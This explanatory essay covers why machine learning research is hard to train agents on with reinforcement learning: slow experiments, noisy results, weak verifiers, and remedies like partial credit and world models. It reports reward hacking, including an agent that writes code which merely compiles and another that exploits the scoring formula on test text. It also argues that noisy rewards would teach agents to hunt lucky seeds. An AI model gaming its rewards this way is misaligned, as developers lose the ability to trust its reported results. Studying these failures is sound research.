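# Why machine learning research is hard to train AI agents on, and how much that delays automated research

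## What does training a research agent require, and why do coding and mathematics supply it more easily?

A research agent is an AI system that plans, codes, runs and interprets machine learning experiments over many steps. AI companies want such agents because machine learning research is how they improve their models, so an agent that did it well would help them build its successors faster. Agents can implement and run complex experiments, as Lin, Wang and colleagues observe in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), but they still struggle to pick the changes that bring a meaningful improvement. A common explanation is that developers can train a model on many thousands of attempts at coding and mathematics problems, each checked automatically, but machine learning research mostly lacks such a check.

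### How the training works

The core of an agent is a language model, a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A surrounding program gives the model a task description and a set of tools, and the model produces an action, usually a piece of code. The program executes the code and adds the output, such as an error message or a score, to the text. The model then produces its next action from the longer text. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for machine learning engineering, where the agent has to build a working predictor for a given dataset. The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, and a program then scores the submission on test data withheld from the agent. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

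Most of what a language model can do comes from imitation. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue this process on a smaller set of good examples, such as records of experts at work. The model can learn a little from every token in an example, so imitation makes good use of the available text. But someone must first produce the right kind of examples, and the model becomes more likely to do what the experts did, whether or not it was best.

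Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of examples. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes its own attempts and an automatic check scores each one. A verifier is whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded. It may be a unit test (a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one), a proof checker or a benchmark score. When the check isn't automatic, the verifier may be another model acting as judge, or a person.

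A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several rollouts of the same task and compares them with one another. Zhou and colleagues give its central quantity, the advantage of rollout i, as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is the rollout's score, μ is the average score of the group and σ is the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Suppose that a model attempts a coding task four times and only the first attempt passes the tests. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The first rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. The update then makes the tokens of the successful rollout more probable and those of the three failures less probable, with a cap on how much any single update can reinforce one attempt.

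The same arithmetic works for a research task if its result can be measured as a number. Lin and colleagues use the validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it did not train on. They score a proposed change by subtracting the changed model's loss from a reference model's loss, so a positive score means the change helped.

If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that the update depends on the spread of scores within a group, regardless of how many attempts were wrong. Training therefore needs tasks that the current model solves only some of the time, and there are fewer of these than there are tasks on file. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and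 Recursive Inference* (2026) reports this problem in a project with 919 training tasks. It compares that supply with the one used for DAPO, a published variant of GRPO. DAPO trained on 17,000 mathematics prompts and sampled 16 responses to each of 512 prompts at every step, for a total of 8,192 scored attempts per step.

Long rollouts weaken the training signal further. GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, as *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) explains, so a good decision in a failed attempt becomes less probable along with the mistake that caused the failure. Working out which earlier decisions caused a later success or failure is called credit assignment, and it is already a problem in mathematics. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the first version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at about 12,000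 tokens per competition problem, and a version from May 2025 at about 23,000. A pass-or-fail mark on an attempt of that length carries at most one bit of information. An agent working on an engineering task may go through dozens of rounds of code and output before it receives any score.

### What makes a task trainable

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make it easy to train a model on a task: people agree on what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in a few seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check closely tracks the solution's real quality, and the score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Wei's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to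 verify. Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* gives a similar but shorter list: the model must be able to start over, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each.

Wei's main support for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also remarks that a benchmark without fast and reliable checks would struggle to become popular. Benchmarks are therefore good evidence that AI solves verifiable tasks quickly, but weak evidence that it struggles with unverifiable ones, because few people have measured those.

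### The stages of research

Whether machine learning research has Wei's five properties depends on which part of the research is considered. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks. It is modeled on O\*NET, an American database that breaks down about 1,000 occupations in the same way. The tasks fall into six categories, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

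Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, presented eight researchers with an example task that shows how the stages differ. The task was to replace a given model's attention mechanism with sparse attention, which needs less computation because each token draws on only some of the others, and then to fine-tune the model and measure its performance. Before this task can be set, somebody has to decide that more efficient attention deserves the effort more than, say, better training data. In the design stage, the team chooses which variants to try, what size of model to use and what would count as a fair comparison. In the build stage, it writes and debugs the code. The run stage is the training itself, and Epoch AI also includes monitoring runs in progress and maintaining the computing cluster. Then somebody has to interpret the result, since a better score may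 come from the new method, luck or a badly tuned comparison. Finally, the team writes up its findings and decides whether to scale the method up, try another variant or drop it.

Automatic checks are mostly available for the middle of this sequence. A program can check whether code runs and whether a loss went down. Owen's task is easy to score because the decision has been made and much of the design fixed before the agent starts. The researchers he interviewed described choosing hypotheses and planning as vital but fairly quick, and said engineering took up most of their time. So an agent could take over a large share of the working hours while people still made the choices that determine whether the work is useful.

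Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it from end to end with little or no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic has adopted the scale for its own research and, in August 2026, placed 26% of the work at level 4, where AI does most of a task under supervision, and none at level 5. Epoch AI calls its own ratings subjective and the list a first attempt, and it warns that AI systems might make progress by routes that look nothing like present human research. It says it drew up the list because forecasters extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure, using it as a proxy for the quantity that matters.

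### Coding, formal mathematics and research compared

Formal mathematics is written in a language so exact that a program called a proof checker can verify every step. In coding, unit tests provide an automatic check. The table compares both fields with machine learning research on the points that matter for training.

| | Coding | Formal mathematics | Machine learning research |
|---|---|---|---|
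| Time to feedback | Seconds for a typical unit test | Usually seconds to minutes for a proof checker | Nearly 200 seconds per execution on standard engineering tasks, by the figures of Zhou and colleagues; hours to weeks for larger training runs |
| Reliability of the check | High where the tests cover the cases that matter; thin tests let faulty code through | Very high for the theorem as stated; the statement itself may be too weak | A loss is exact for one run but shifts with random starting values, model size and training set-up; no program scores the worth of a question |
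| Supply of tasks | Large: public software projects, many with tests attached | Large for problems with known answers, smaller for theorems in formal language | Small: Lin and colleagues had 40 training tasks |
| Recorded examples | Public code with its revision history | Libraries of machine-checked proofs, besides textbooks and papers | Finished papers and code; few records of failed runs or of the reasons for decisions |

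Coding and mathematics do better on every row, though their checks are imperfect. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a paper on programs that come with a proof of correctness, notes that a program can pass because the specification was weak or because a helper function revealed the answer. When its training scheme gave partial credit for programs that merely compiled, the model increasingly wrote templates that compile. This is a mild case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the task's designers did not intend. In these fields, a developer can often repair the check by writing more tests or a stricter specification. Wei points out more generally that work done in advance, such as preparing an answer key, can make a task much easier to verify.

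Research is harder to score than coding or mathematics. One of Owen's interviewees asked what to conclude when an agent tries a method from a paper and reports failure. The method may not work, or the agent may have made a mistake in the code, and a low score is consistent with both. Existing research records don't make up for the lack of a good score. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 300 executed proposals from their training tasks, but on held-out tasks its suggestions still produced worse target models on average than the reference recipe did.

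Training a research agent the way developers train coding agents is difficult for four reasons. First, experiments are slow, so each score takes far more time and computing than a unit test does. Second, results are noisy. Two runs of an experiment that differ only in their random starting values end with different scores, a variation called seed noise, and a small gain may be only seed noise. Third, findings depend on scale. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and one of Owen's interviewees described training methods that had never worked on small models and now work on big ones. Fourth, good research is hard to check, because it may be unclear for years whether a question was worth asking.

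Researchers disagree about which of these is the main bottleneck. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) says it is running experiments, at least for scaling up reinforcement learning for research agents. A survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), finds that it is often verifying what an agent did. The two papers probably concern different tasks. When a task already has a score, the main remaining obstacle is the time it takes to get that score, but faster experiments would not provide a score for a task that lacks one.

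### Hard to train on, or hard to do?

How hard research is to train on depends on the signal a developer can collect, while how hard it is to do depends on the skill it demands. People often argue for one difficulty and conclude the other, but Wei's examples show that a task can have one without the other. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but a moment to check. Proposing a new diet takes a moment, but testing it on a general population takes years. Among research tasks, an open conjecture stated in a formal language may defeat every living mathematician, even though a computer could check any proposed proof perfectly.

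If a task is so hard that the model never succeeds, every attempt in a group gets the same score. The advantage formula then gives zero for each attempt, so the model learns nothing, even if the check is flawless. Developers can get around this by using easier versions of the task or giving partial credit, as long as they already have a way to check the work.

A model may do a task well without having trained on it. Karpathy says that where no check exists, ability has to come from generalisation (skill that carries over from other tasks) or from imitation, which he considers weaker. Poor feedback therefore delays research agents only to the extent that generalisation and imitation fall short. The verifier's law does not cover how much skill carries over from coding and mathematics to research, which is an empirical question.

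The claims also imply different remedies. If the missing signal is the main problem, a trustworthy verifier of research should bring fast progress. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) makes a similar argument from two case studies in which agents wrote research papers. It suggests a "generator-verifier gap". AI reviewers rejected the agents' drafts, so they might be able to tell good research from bad and supply a reward for training. But human experts also judged both papers unfit to accept, and the study acknowledges that the AI reviewers may simply reject everything. The agents also had the reviews while they worked but did not use them to rethink their data or methods. That looks more like a weakness in doing research than a shortage of feedback, although training on such reviews might correct it.

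## How much do slow experiments hold back reinforcement learning?

The time and compute that reinforcement learning needs depend on how long each attempt takes and how much the model can learn from it. Machine learning experiments are slow, and when the only feedback is a pass or a fail, the model learns no more from a long experiment than from a short one.

### The cost of one update

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 tasks, samples 8 rollouts of each task and lets the agent execute code 20 times per rollout. One pass over the tasks takes 100 × 8 × 20 = 16,000 executions. If each execution is a unit test lasting 2 seconds, the pass takes 32,000 seconds, or about 9 hours on one machine. Zhou and colleagues measured about 200 seconds per execution for machine learning engineering, and at that speed the pass takes about 890 hours, or 37 days. The difference in cost is probably even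 larger, because unit tests usually run on ordinary processors, while many machine learning experiments need graphics processing units (GPUs), which are more expensive.

The developer can shorten the wait by running all 800 rollouts at once on 800 machines. But the executions within a rollout must run one after another, because the agent reads each result before it writes the next program. Twenty executions of 200 seconds each take 67 minutes, however many machines the developer uses.

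The table extends the calculation to larger experiments. It assumes one update per pass and leaves out the time the model needs to write its programs. The sizes in the last two rows are illustrative.

| One attempt | Computing for one pass (800 attempts) | Shortest wait for one update | Shortest wait for 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 unit tests of 2 seconds | 9 machine-hours | 40 seconds | 67 minutes |
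| 20 engineering runs of 200 seconds | 890 machine-hours | 67 minutes | 4.6 days |
| A 40-hour experiment on one GPU | 32,000 GPU-hours | 40 hours | 5.5 months |
| A three-week training run on 1,000 GPUs | 403 million GPU-hours | 3 weeks | Nearly 6 years |

Zhou and colleagues trained their models for 100 updates, each using 16 tasks with 4 rollouts per task. They describe training at 200 seconds per execution as infeasible. At that speed, though, 64 GPUs working in parallel would finish the executions in under five days, which a large AI company could afford. But the 200-second average comes from programs written by one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a competitive solution may need much longer. Zhou and colleagues allowed up to four hours per execution when they tested their trained models. Slow feedback therefore makes this kind of training more expensive for short engineering exercises and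 rules it out for tasks that involve full-size training runs.

Day-long tasks fall in between. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) is a benchmark of 134 tasks, some of them in machine learning, that each keep an agent busy for at least 12 hours. Evaluating agents on it took roughly 38,000 hours of interaction. A reinforcement learning update based on 800 attempts of 12 hours each would take 9,600 hours, so the whole evaluation used about as many hours as four updates would.

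### How much an attempt can teach

A pass-or-fail reward carries the most information when the result is hardest to predict. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information per rollout, in bits, is at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result provides the most information, an average of 1 bit, when the success rate is 50%. The average falls to about 0.47 bits at a 10% success rate and 0.08 at 1%, because nearly every attempt fails. Under GRPO, a group of eight rollouts with a 1% success rate has only a 7.7% chance of containing a success, so in a batch of 100 such tasks, about 92 would contribute nothing to the update. If each attempt takes 40 GPU-hours, each bit takes about 500 GPU-hours at a 1% success rate, compared with 40 at 50%.

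In an essay that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that reinforcement learning on tasks that take a person an hour and a half offers around a millionth as much information per unit of computing as pre-training does. In pre-training, each token gives the model at most about 16 bits of information at the start and perhaps 3 for most of the process. Ord guesses that an agent produces about a million tokens on an hour-and-a-half task and then receives at most one bit. The ratio worsens as tasks grow longer. Ord cites Steve Newman's point that a model learning to run month-long projects would gain only one bit a month.

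Ord calls these figures ceilings because a model may learn less than the maximum from either method. A bit about whether an attempt succeeded may also be more useful than a bit about the wording of a hasty internet comment. His best guess is that, because of the shortage of information, a model improves little outside the tasks it trained on, even as it becomes very good at those. If so, training on quick engineering tasks would do little to improve a model at the rest of research.

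*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (July 2026), a reply, tries to explain why reinforcement learning works much better than the bit count would suggest. Models often make strong gains within a few hundred updates, and sometimes within ten. Fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts provides a signal on every token, yet it tends to improve the model less. The essay argues that most of the information in next-token prediction is unrelated to success at the task and so acts as noise, whereas the single bit from a reward is entirely about success. This explanation is presented as speculative, and the essay reports no new experiments, but the comparison with fine-tuning is a good reason not to read Ord's ratio as a ratio of usefulness.

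The reply agrees with Ord that there are few bits, and argues that reinforcement learning can only make small, precise changes to a model that already succeeds some of the time. Developers have to bring the model to that point with ordinary training on similar data. In a companion essay, Ord argued that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more computing to match the gain from 100 times more computing when the model is used. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that such estimates rest on little data.

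For research agents, the disagreement is about how many updates training needs. If ten were enough and each attempt lasted three weeks, training would take 30 weeks. That is slow but conceivable for a company that could pay for thousands of such attempts. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, reports 461 updates over three training runs and calls this few, since larger projects often use thousands. At three weeks each, 461 updates would take more than 26 years.

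### Why training favours quick programs

Slow experiments can also distort what the agent learns. In synchronous training, the developer waits for every rollout in a batch to finish before updating the model, so machines that finish early sit idle. *Heddle* (2026), which presents a system for managing rollouts, reports that the slowest rollout in a coding workload took more than four times as long as the median. Asynchronous training keeps the machines busy by updating the model as results arrive, but results from quick programs arrive first, and slow programs may hit a time limit before they return anything.

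Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, observed the effect on tasks from MLE-bench, a collection of 75 past competitions from the data science site Kaggle. On a task to classify online requests for free pizza, the agent's programs ran faster and faster as training went on, until it settled on logistic regression, a simple statistical method that finished in under a second and scored 0.64, which was worse than slower programs scored.

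Yang and colleagues explain the bias by counting samples. If the model chooses action a in situation s with probability π(a|s), and the action takes time Δt, then a training period of length T yields about

n = π(a|s) · T / Δt

samples of it. Suppose that the agent chooses equally often between a program that takes 1 second and one that takes 100 seconds. By this formula, the quick program supplies 100 samples for every one from the slow program. Even if the slow program has ten times the advantage, the quick one moves the model ten times as much.

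Their remedy, the duration-aware gradient, multiplies each action's contribution by the time it took:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₖ Δtₖ · ∇ log π(aₖ|sₖ) · Â(sₖ, aₖ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, Â is the estimated advantage, and the sum runs over the steps of the attempt. Multiplying by Δt cancels the division by Δt in the sample count, so only the action's probability and advantage affect the update. In practice, Yang and colleagues divide each duration by the batch average to avoid very large updates.

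The sample count is a simplification that holds if each kind of program gets a share of machine time equal to its probability. If each machine finishes one program before drawing the next, quick and slow programs return results equally often in the long run, except for those that time out. The bias is then mostly limited to early training, when the first results all come from quick programs, and the correction could be too large. No weighting can recover a program that timed out, because it never returned a score.

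With the correction, the agent found slower but better programs, such as ones that used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that average run times still tended to fall during training, so the correction only partly solved the problem.

*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) introduces a later method that trains the agent to maximise reward per unit of time. The method estimates the agent's long-run rate of reward, multiplies it by each action's duration, and subtracts the result from that action's reward. If the agent normally earns 0.001 points per second, a program that takes 100 seconds longer has to earn an extra 0.1 points to be worth the time. This suits a developer who wants many decent results from a fixed budget. But research often depends on a single expensive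 experiment whose value is hard to put on the same scale, and the duration-aware gradient suits that case better.

### Giving credit for partial success

If every failed program gets the same score, one that crashes while loading the data does as well as one that trains a good model but saves its predictions to the wrong folder. Yang and colleagues found that this could lead an agent to avoid machine learning altogether. When asked to find the phrase that carries a tweet's sentiment, the agent learned to code the scoring formula itself and search the test text for a phrase that scored well on it.

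They addressed this with partial credit. A separate, unchanging copy of the original model adds print statements to the agent's program, marking stages such as loading the data, building the model and training it. A program that doesn't produce a valid submission scores −10, plus 0.1 for each expected statement that appears in the output. A program that does produce one receives its competition score instead, generally between −1 and 1. The copy has to be separate because an agent that wrote its own print statements could earn credit by printing "loaded data" without loading any.

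Partial credit made average scores rise faster, and fewer training runs ended without a valid solution. But it adds information only about failures. A program that completes every stage but the last still scores around −9.5, and the reward for valid submissions is unchanged.

With both changes, Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with 3 billion parameters, beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by an average of 22% over 12 tasks. Claude received no additional training but worked inside AIDE, a program that keeps a tree of candidate solutions and builds on the best. Qwen had the best final score of all the models compared on 8 of the 12 tasks. On a task about matching phrases from patents, it scored 0.527, while Claude scored 0.805.

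The comparison is biased towards the trained model. The model was rewarded by the same grader that produced the final results, and its reported score is the best of 128 samples, while AIDE picks its submission using validation data. Yang and colleagues also trained a separate model for each task, taking one to three days on eight GPUs, and chose tasks that the untrained model could sometimes solve. Each attempt was a single program, so the experiment avoided the long chains of executions that make research rollouts slow. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can work on machine learning tasks with runs of modest length, but it doesn't show that one agent can learn a general skill this way.

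### Making the experiments smaller

Zhou and colleagues' system, SandMLE, is designed to reduce the delay by using smaller datasets. Most of the execution time in existing tasks comes from the size of the datasets, which average about 4 million samples. Cutting down a real dataset would break its fixed test set and make comparisons with the original competitors meaningless, so they built new tasks with 50 to 200 samples each.

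Language models build the tasks in four steps. One model extracts the structure of a real task, moves it to a new subject and invents a hidden rule that links the data to the correct answers. A second writes code to generate the data, a third writes the scoring program and a fourth writes the task description. For example, the system turned a competition on identifying animals in photographs into a task on classifying road damage in 147 artificial images, with motion blur added to make it harder. Zhou and colleagues generated 1,200 candidates from 60 real tasks. Automatic checks left 912 valid tasks, and the researchers used 848 of those for training.

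The average execution time fell from 196 seconds to 14. At that speed, the pass of 16,000 executions above would take about 64 machine-hours instead of roughly 870. The reward again included partial credit: 0.1 for correct formatting, 0.3 for a valid submission and the remaining 0.6 in stages for beating four performance thresholds.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the models on 22 real competitions not used in training. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model won medals (bronze, silver or gold) in 5 competitions, up from 3. The 14-billion model won medals in 5, up from 4, and the 30-billion model in 6, up from 3. Models of the same sizes trained instead to imitate recorded attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet won 3, 4 and 5 medals, respectively. When the researchers rewarded only formatting and gold-level performance, the largest model won 3 medals instead of 6. This suggests that the intermediate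 rewards matter, although rewarding no performance below gold is an unusually harsh alternative.

These results are encouraging because the gains carried over from tiny artificial tasks to real ones. But the gains amounted to one to three competitions, and they depended on the program around the model. Inside AIDE, one such program, the 30-billion-parameter model won 3 medals both before and after training.

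The smaller tasks leave out several parts of real research. An agent working with a dataset of 150 samples has little reason to train a large model, manage memory across many GPUs or decide whether a long run is worth continuing. The correct answers follow a formula that a language model wrote, so a good solution recovers an invented pattern. Zhou and colleagues exclude from the update any rollout in which a program runs for more than 90 seconds, so the agent never learns from slow experiments, even those that would have succeeded. An agent can also become skilled at small experiments without learning which of their findings hold at large scale.

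### Predicting the result without running the experiment

Another way to save time is to predict the output of some programs instead of running them. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 497,056 programs and their outputs. Given a new program, a description of the data, the installed software and the time limit, the model predicts the program's output, including error messages, training logs and the validation score. Such a model is called a world model because it predicts how an action will affect the agent's surroundings.

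On 1,700 programs held out from training, the predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best of the larger models that received only a prompt. The predicted validation score was within 5% of the real one for 78.1% of programs. Predicting the score is partly easy, since a simple baseline that used only past results for the same task achieved 55.2%.

An agent can use the predictions to compare several candidate programs and run only the most promising one. The world model also gives a confidence score, and the system runs the chosen program for real when that score is low. It always runs a program that it predicts will beat the best score so far, so a false prediction cannot become the final result. It never runs a program that it predicts will time out.

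Ko and colleagues tested this on 17 competitions, with three runs each and a limit of 12 hours per run. Without the world model, the agent reached the 45th percentile of the human leaderboard on average and spent 9.9 hours executing programs. The best version with the world model reached the 55th percentile with 5.7 hours of execution. Across five ways of choosing candidates, not running programs when the world model was confident in its prediction cut execution time by 30 to 40%. The effects on quality are less certain because many differences between versions are no larger than their standard errors.

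The world model's predictions are least reliable where research needs them most. All 17 competitions had appeared in its training data, though the test programs had not. On three competitions it had never seen, its accuracy fell to 53.3%. It was also worst at predicting timeouts, the mistakes that waste the most time. New research ideas differ from past programs almost by definition, so a model trained on past programs has less relevant data for predicting their results. Collecting the training data also took half a million executions, about 31 times as many as the pass of 100 tasks.

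Ko and colleagues used the world model to guide an agent's search, without updating the agent. If the same 30 to 40% saving applied to reinforcement learning, a pass that now takes 890 machine-hours would still take 530 to 620. A developer could save far more by using predicted scores as the reward and running almost no experiments. But the predictor would then be the verifier, and the agent would earn reward for any program the predictor overrated, even one that didn't work.

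## How does noise in experimental results corrupt the reward?

Even if a developer can afford to run every experiment, the scores may be misleading, because the result of a single run depends partly on chance. If an agent changes a training recipe and the resulting model scores one point higher, the agent gets the same reward whether the change helped or the run was lucky.

### Where the variation comes from

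A neural network's parameters start at random values, and the training program shuffles the order of the examples. A number called the random seed determines both. Luck also affects the search for good hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues measured these sources separately on five tasks, including image classification. They varied the starting values 200 times while holding everything else fixed, then did the same for data order and the other random parts of training. The largest source of variance was the random split of examples into training and test sets. Starting values generally produced less than half as much variance, and data order and hyperparameter search each produced about as much as starting values.

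Training runs with the same random seed can still give different results. GPUs may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and training can amplify the difference. This doesn't happen in every set-up. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) repeated six small training runs and got final parameters identical to the last bit. Changing the hardware can have a larger effect. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models on five computing clusters, and one model's score on a mathematics benchmark varied by up to 8%.

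The AIME 2024 benchmark has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. If a model can solve 30% of problems like these, its score on a random set of 30 has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30), or 8.4 points. With 1,000 problems, the standard deviation would be 1.4 points.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A standard formula gives the number of runs needed for each of the two versions being compared:

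n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same version, and δ is the true difference the researcher hopes to detect. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ (80% power). If δ equals σ, n = 2 × 2.8² ≈ 15.7, so each version needs 16 runs, and halving δ quadruples the number.

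| True effect | Runs per version | GPU-hours for one comparison, at 40 per run |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the noise | 4 | 320 |
| Equal to the noise | 16 | 1,280 |
| Half the noise | 63 | 5,040 |
| A quarter of the noise | 252 | 20,160 |

The smallest figures are slightly optimistic because the formula treats σ as known, but a researcher usually has to estimate it from the same few runs.

Researchers have often used far fewer runs. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). This single split shows that such a difference can arise from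 seeds alone, but not how often it does. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), which applies this kind of power calculation to reinforcement learning, reports that every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. With five runs per version, a difference must be about 1.8 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected.

### How large the noise is

Bouthillier and colleagues found that the variation in results on their tasks was about as large as the typical improvement between successive published records. They also simulated a researcher who runs each method once and accepts any gain at least as large as a typical published one. This researcher accepted a useless method about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the meaningful improvements.

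The problem persists in work on language models. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested small reasoning models that other groups had built by training a compact version of DeepSeek-R1 further with reinforcement learning. One group had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks, but the re-test showed no statistically significant improvement. Of the 1.5-billion-parameter models in this family, only DeepScaleR showed robust gains across benchmarks. Noise doesn't explain all such results, because reinforcement learning did produce significant gains when it started from a base model without DeepSeek's additional training.

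These tests varied only the seed used to generate answers, so they leave out the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured that variation by fine-tuning a model repeatedly with different seeds. It was about twice as large as the ±3.4 points of uncertainty from having only 1,000 test questions. *Memory or a Clock?* separated the two kinds of noise for small agents in a grid world. Evaluation noise accounted for 16% of the variance between seeds for one type of network and 37% for another. Most of the variance therefore came from some seeds producing better agents, and more careful testing would not have removed it.

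Research agents' own experiments have similar noise. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to improve language models, reports results over three training seeds. Most standard deviations are between one and three points, and the largest is 6.9, on coding. On science questions, the final models from two agents scored 30.1 and 31.6 on average, with standard deviations of about 1.1 and 1.5. By the formula above, confirming a 1.5-point difference would take about 13 runs for each agent.

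Some experiments are much less noisy. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for coding, found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion parameters and about 0.5 or less for models with 32 billion. With a standard deviation of 0.5, four runs per version are enough to detect a one-point gain. But these runs train a larger model, so the comparison may still take more compute.

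### Why the winner looks better than it is

Agents usually try several ideas and keep the one with the best score. If K runs are equally good and their noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best score is on average κσ above the true value, where

κ = K ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ᴷ⁻¹ dx

In this formula, φ(x) is the probability density of one run scoring x, and Φ(x)ᴷ⁻¹ is the probability that all the others score lower. The result is 1.03 for 4 runs, 1.54 for 10 and about 2.5 for 100. So the best of ten equally good runs looks about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is, an effect called the winner's curse.

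When the candidates also differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the real share as

h² = s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the spread in true quality and e is the noise that differs between candidates. Suppose that ten recipes differ in quality by a standard deviation of 1 point and the noise is 2 points. The winner will appear to beat the average recipe by about 3.4 points. Only a fifth of that lead, 0.7 points, is real.

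Hu and Tang tested this on language models that rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by topic. In each round, the model writes four new versions, and the program keeps the best one if it beats the current version on a small set of selection questions. The noise comes from the small number of questions instead of from seeds, but the arithmetic is the same. With 16 questions, the final selection score overstated accuracy on 600 separate questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256, it overstated accuracy by 1 to 5 points. When one model started from an instruction that was already good, the average measured gains with 16 questions were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while the real changes were −2.2 and 0.

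The effect can also be small. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) examined programs that automatically choose a predictor for a dataset and measured the bias from picking the one with the best test score. The bias was 0.11 points with 2 candidates and 0.27 with 80, about a fifth of the theoretical upper bound. One likely reason is that candidates tested on the same questions share much of their luck, and shared luck doesn't affect which one scores highest.

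### What the training loop learns

Noise that averages to zero slows training without changing its direction. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves this for REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative of GRPO. If each reward contains independent noise with variance σ², the expected update stays the same. A bad idea that becomes more likely after a lucky result in one batch becomes less likely again in another. The noise adds at most Cσ²/K to the variance of the update, where K is the number of rollouts and C depends on the model and the length of the rollouts.

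In the ten-recipe example, noise raises the variance of the scores from 1 to 5, so a developer would need about five times as many rollouts to estimate the update equally well. With the 40-hour experiments from the previous section, a pass would then take 160,000 GPU-hours instead of 32,000.

GRPO can amplify this noise. Tied scores don't change the model, but equally good attempts almost never tie when the score is a noisy number. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then magnifies even tiny differences, so the luckiest of eight identical ideas gets an advantage of about +1.5. These random updates cancel out over many groups, but the developer has paid for experiments from which the model learned nothing.

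A systematic error in the reward is worse than random noise because more rollouts don't average it out. Timor and colleagues show that the expected update then points towards the true reward plus the error. Random noise becomes systematic error once the agent can influence how much it affects the reward. Suppose that noise between seeds has a standard deviation of 2 points and the reward is the best score an agent reports. An agent that runs an unchanged recipe with ten seeds earns about 3.1 points above the baseline on average, while an agent that finds a real one-point improvement and runs it once earns an average of 1. Training would therefore teach the model to search for lucky seeds.

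A reward for breaking a record has a similar flaw. If the record is two standard deviations above a recipe's true score, the recipe breaks it by luck about 2% of the time. A recipe with the same average but twice the spread breaks it 16% of the time. Training on this reward therefore favours unstable recipes. It also favours small test sets, if the agent is allowed to choose them, because their scores are noisier.

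A record score set by luck can also block later progress. If the current best score is 3 points too high, an idea that improves the recipe by 2 points looks like a failure. Hu and Tang call this "lock-in". Their results are consistent with lock-in, though they did not isolate it as a cause.

### What the remedies cost

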